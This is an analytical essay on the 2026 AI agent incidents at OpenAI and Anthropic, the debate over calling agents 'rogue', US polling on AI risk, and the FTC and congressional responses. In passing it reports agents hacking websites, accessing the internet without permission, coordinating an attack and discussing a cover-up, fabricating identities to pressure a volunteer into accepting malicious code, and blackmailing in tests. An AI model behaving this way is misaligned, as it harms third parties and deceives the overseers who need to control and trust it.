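Many headlines described AI models that had "gone rogue" or "escaped". Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who studies consciousness, objected in early August that such language makes the systems harder to control. Ahmed (2026) quotes him in *'Going rogue'* as saying that Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Ahmed also cites the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who uses "accountability laundering" to describe a situation where the designer, the business customer and the user can each say that responsibility is unclear. Language that makes the machine seem to have acted for itself adds another party to blame.

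The Associated Press took a similar view in September. It warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*. The AP also told them to explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect. This is good advice whatever one thinks about machine minds, because telling readers that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards before its models got out of a test informs them much more than saying that an AI went rogue.

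Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, went further. He argued that "rogue" implies an independent decision to do something forbidden, and that there was no evidence anyone had forbidden OpenAI's agents to hack. The agents had been collecting data and started hacking when websites did not give them what they needed. He proposed forbidding hacking, restricting what agents can reach and regulating the companies.

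Higgins is right that developers decide what agents can access, but his account does not fit everything on record. Weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff had seen agents access the internet without permission. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos model had invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused, and the institute said nobody had specifically prompted the deception. An instruction not to hack would probably help, but in Anthropic's blackmail tests, explicit prohibitions reduced misbehaviour without ending it.

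Some of this disagreement is about facts that outsiders don't have. If OpenAI's barriers were weak or badly designed, "careless" describes the incident better than "rogue". Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, pointed out that the investigation by METR and Redwood Research did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so it is hard to tell how much the agents had to overcome.

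### The case for human language

On 29 August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account of the incident in "plain English". He wrote that three "secret AI civilizations" had arisen one after another inside OpenAI, and that agents "felt" the passage of time. Seth called the account "dangerously misleading". Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, had asked researchers the day before to stop using words such as "suicide" for an agent's shutdown.

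The defenders' best argument is that mechanical language also misleads. About 1,200 agents had coordinated on message boards they had built, planned an attack and discussed how to cover it up. Calling this a software fault leaves out what made it alarming. Henry Shevlin, another philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued that people who think of these systems as tools will imagine them as "far more inert, passive, and dumb than they really are". An OpenAI researcher known online as roon thought that picturing "guys living in computers" would prepare people better for what is coming. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) found that a researcher's employer did not predict which side they took.

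Futrelle showed that people can be alarmed by AI agents without believing that the agents have feelings. He wrote that agents cannot feel excitement but can certainly act as though they do. He also quoted Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, who feared that later swarms would hide their tracks better and that there might never be such a clear "warning shot" again. If she is right, it is reasonable to react strongly to an incident that did little damage.

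Separating words for behaviour from words for experience makes the two sides easier to reconcile. Investigators can check in the transcripts whether agents planned, coordinated or concealed something, but not whether an agent felt giddy or sacrificed itself in any sense a person would recognise. Patel's account used both kinds of word, so some critics could accept its timeline but reject its vocabulary.

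The claim that human-like language makes the public excuse companies has less support. Hou and colleagues found that such wording had no effect on whom people held responsible. After two months of "rogue" headlines, 73 per cent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Lange said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The poll cannot show how people would have answered under different headlines, but it shows little sign of companies escaping blame.

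### The case that the industry is exaggerating

Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, rejected all of this coverage. He argued that talk of extinction helps technology companies overstate what their software can do, win laws that protect them from competitors and distance executives from their own decisions. He also argued that it distracts the public from pollution, harm to workers and the automation of systems that already treat people badly.

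Bode's best point is that Coxon reported what insiders believed but did not release documents that would let outsiders judge whether they were right. Bode's argument is much weaker against the incidents themselves, because Hugging Face and a British government institute documented some of them, and neither needed to make OpenAI or Anthropic look powerful. His suspicion about protective laws gained some support in October, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording, which it called "not precise enough."

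Each account leads to a different remedy. People who think the models pursue their own goals want stronger containment, slower development or a ban on more capable systems. People who blame careless companies want liability, inspection and tighter permissions. Bode wants the public to press for working regulators and rules on existing harms. These remedies can be combined. Futrelle, for example, used some of the most alarming language and asked for aggressive regulation of the companies.

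### How many incidents there were

Counts of incidents varied by source. OpenAI published 19 cases and METR documented 44, but Axios, as quoted by Higgins, reported on 26 September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating "tens of thousands of incidents" that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Some of those came from tests in which staff tried to make a model misbehave. The counts also differ because companies choose which events to publish, while an item in an internal log may be one questionable step by one agent.

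The Loss of Control Observatory relies on posts on X to track cases of AI systems acting against people's wishes. Its count has much the same problem as the news-based databases. It can rise because agents misbehave more, because more people use agents, or because a month of headlines has taught users to recognise and post about such behaviour. It also misses anything that happens inside a company and that nobody there makes public. This is a serious gap for the summer of 2026, because most of the cases OpenAI disclosed occurred in its own training and testing.

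### What changed in the polls

An effect of the incidents on opinion can show up only in a question that pollsters asked both before and after OpenAI's admission on 21 July. Several organisations have repeated a question about AI:

- Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI makes people more concerned or more excited, as McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report. It also asks about jobs, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*.
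- Quinnipiac University asks about harm in daily life (Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) gives the results), and Gallup (2026) asks about harm in general.
- Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* compares people's confidence that AI will act in the public interest.
- YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with 2026.
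- Reuters/Ipsos has asked about AI's impact on society since March 2026.

| What Americans said | Earlier | Latest | Latest interviews after 21 July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 50% in 2025 | 52% in June 2026 | No |
| AI will mean fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew) | 64% in 2024 | 71% in June 2026 | No |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac) | 11 points lower in April 2025 | 55% in March 2026 | No |
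| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 | Probably not |
| Confident that AI will act in the public interest (Rutgers) | 46% in late 2024 | 46% in August 2026 | Yes |
| AI has a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% in September 2026 | Yes |
| Liberals worried that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in September 2026 | Yes |
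| Conservatives worried about the same (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in September 2026 | Yes |

Most of the rise in hostility came before the incidents. Semafor described Gallup's result as the end of two years of improving attitudes. Gallup published it about a week after OpenAI's admission, but had probably finished the interviews by the time of the admission. The large jump in concern in Pew's polls came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT spread and scientists signed the statement on extinction. Concern then stayed between 50 and 52 per cent through the first lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and the scandal over Grok's images. If coverage of particular incidents had a large effect on general concern, concern should have risen in that period.

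Only the Rutgers and YouGov comparisons include results from both before and after July, and their earlier results are years old. Rutgers found no overall change, though its August survey was too early to measure any effect of Coxon's resignation. The Reuters/Ipsos figure was the highest since the question began in March, but the three-point rise could be chance, because a difference between two polls of this size must be about four points to be statistically significant at the usual level. The best evidence is compatible with a small effect on general opinion but doesn't support a large one.

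### What people said in September

Pollsters also wrote new questions that closely followed the news. They asked more about extinction and a slowdown, which Coxon and Amodei had raised, than about break-ins.

Politico surveyed more than 2,000 adults in September. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17 per cent were almost certain that it could. These results don't support Landymore's headline that most Americans were "terrified", because respondents were judging how likely this was, not how afraid they felt, and "moderate" might mean 5 per cent to one person and 40 to another. Only 26 per cent shared Bode's view that AI leaders were giving such warnings as a marketing stunt.

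Support for action depended on how drastic it was:

- In Politico's poll, 48 per cent agreed that AI was advanced enough for developers to pause.
- In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, 55 per cent said slowing down would be good and 13 per cent said it would be bad.
- In a poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast (Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

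The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from 18 September, likewise said that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

Results from different pollsters are a poor guide to trends. In May, 71 per cent had told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast. The AP-NORC figure is lower, but this is more likely because the two organisations reached different people or asked in a slightly different way than because Americans became calmer over a summer of break-ins. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that offering a middle answer greatly changes the numbers, since many people choose it. But in all five, more people were negative about AI than positive.

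### Which risks come first

Jobs were the most widely shared worry before July. Besides Pew's 71 per cent, nearly eight in ten people told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. After the incidents, concern about control was just as common. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most people also gave high importance to the environment and economic growth, about half to innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

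The AP-NORC result may not reflect a real change since October 2025, when Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs were the most compelling and those about extinction the least. "Keeping AI under human control" is easy to agree with and covers everything from a faulty agent to the end of humanity. The earlier test also made people choose between messages, while AP-NORC let them rate every goal as important. Nobody had asked a comparable version of the AP-NORC question before July.

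The polls are weakest as evidence of how people rank problems against one another, which is the subject of agenda-setting theory. The September polls asked people about AI, so they show that Americans had opinions on it, but not whether they ranked it above inflation or war. The best sign of attention is that 69 per cent told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, but even after allowing for that, the figure would be high for a story about industrial policy.

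### Incidents, a resignation and party politics

The effect of the break-ins cannot be separated from that of Coxon's resignation, because OpenAI's technical report, Patel's account, the resignation, Hubinger's estimate, Amodei's essay and the news about RubyGems all came between the August and September Reuters/Ipsos polls. Daily interviews in September might have shown whether opinion moved after one of them. The incidents also added to the resignation's impact, since a warning about machines out of control would have sounded more speculative in June.

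Worries about jobs had risen before anyone outside OpenAI knew about its agents, so they have a different cause. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, reported that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. The youngest adults were the most pessimistic.

Party politics explains some of the changes in opinion that the incidents cannot. Worry about the end of humanity rose by 19 points among liberals from 2023 to 2026 and hardly changed among conservatives, although both had the chance to read about the same events. In the Rutgers surveys, Democrats' confidence in AI fell from 56 to 44 per cent while Republicans' rose from 45 to 56 per cent. The average stayed the same only because these changes cancelled out. President Trump, who backs fast AI development, took office between those surveys, so Republicans may have been following him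 and Democrats reacting against him. News outlets on the left and right also emphasise different risks, which may have widened the gap.

The parties' supporters differ less on regulation. Rutgers found that 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

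### The FTC's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission could act without a new law. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law, as part of an investigation it had begun that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

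This response matches the coverage closely and treats the incidents as the conduct of companies. But the agency's power is over unfair or deceptive practices, which fits a company that misled customers about its safeguards better than one whose research model broke into a third party's server. Hugging Face was harmed by OpenAI's test, not by anything OpenAI had sold it. Even so, the investigation may matter more to the companies than any headline. Anthropic said it could bring significant costs and changes to how its models are designed.

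### The bills in Congress

The vivid version of the story had reached Congress by September. In a post that Higgins criticises, Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, wrote that the agents had "selected a leader, had kamikaze agents, and executed an attack". But the Republican-led House was in recess until November, and Trump opposed slowing AI development because of competition with China.

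By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a much more drastic bill in September.

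| Proposal | What sets it apart | How it bears on the summer's incidents |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Evaluations might find dangerous abilities, but no standard would require better containment |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Release approval would not have stopped OpenAI's test, because the main model was never meant for release |
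| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties; power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Evaluators could have seen the warnings in May and June, and Hugging Face could have had a clearer claim |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Bans superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits; pauses advanced development | A pause might have prevented the test, but the bill is mainly about future systems |

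The liability rule is the provision in the SAFE AI Act that relates most directly to the news, since it would cover non-customers harmed by an agent, including Hugging Face and the Australian government. The inspectors would address OpenAI's failure to act on its own warnings, but an inspector without the power to halt a test would have been of limited use.

Release approval addresses what people might do with a powerful model once they can get it, a danger that got much less attention in these months. Unlike a rule written only around the latest story, evaluations could also cover abilities that have caused no incident yet, such as help with making weapons. The power to limit how fast capabilities grow, like the Sanders and Casar bill, responds more to Coxon's warning than to the break-ins. Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November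 2026) that the bill would apply to existing systems. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

None of these main provisions deals with jobs, although the public rated protecting workers as highly as human control. Legislators may address jobs in other bills, but their proposals on advanced AI follow the summer's events and warnings more closely than they follow the polls.

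### Whether attention had faded by December

Officials were still paying attention to AI. In early December Sanders called it a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again urged a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026). The three bills were still pending, and the FTC had widened its inquiry. It is less clear whether the public was still as worried. Roser's comparison came out in mid-November, but it used different surveys rather than one repeated over time, and its Pew figures date from June.

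The subject of the coverage was changing, though. In late November AI leaders were arguing about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent machines. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) reported that the fall in technology shares reflected investors' fears about returns on AI spending and about whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. This resembles Downs's third stage, in which people begin to see what a remedy would cost. It is too early to identify the fourth stage, because new disclosures continued well into October and only a few weeks have passed since.

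Downs's cycle also suggests that public attention may fade before the bill that best matches the incidents, the SAFE AI Act, takes effect. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If the new Congress passed it in its first month, January 2027, they would start in July 2028, two years after the break-in at Hugging Face.
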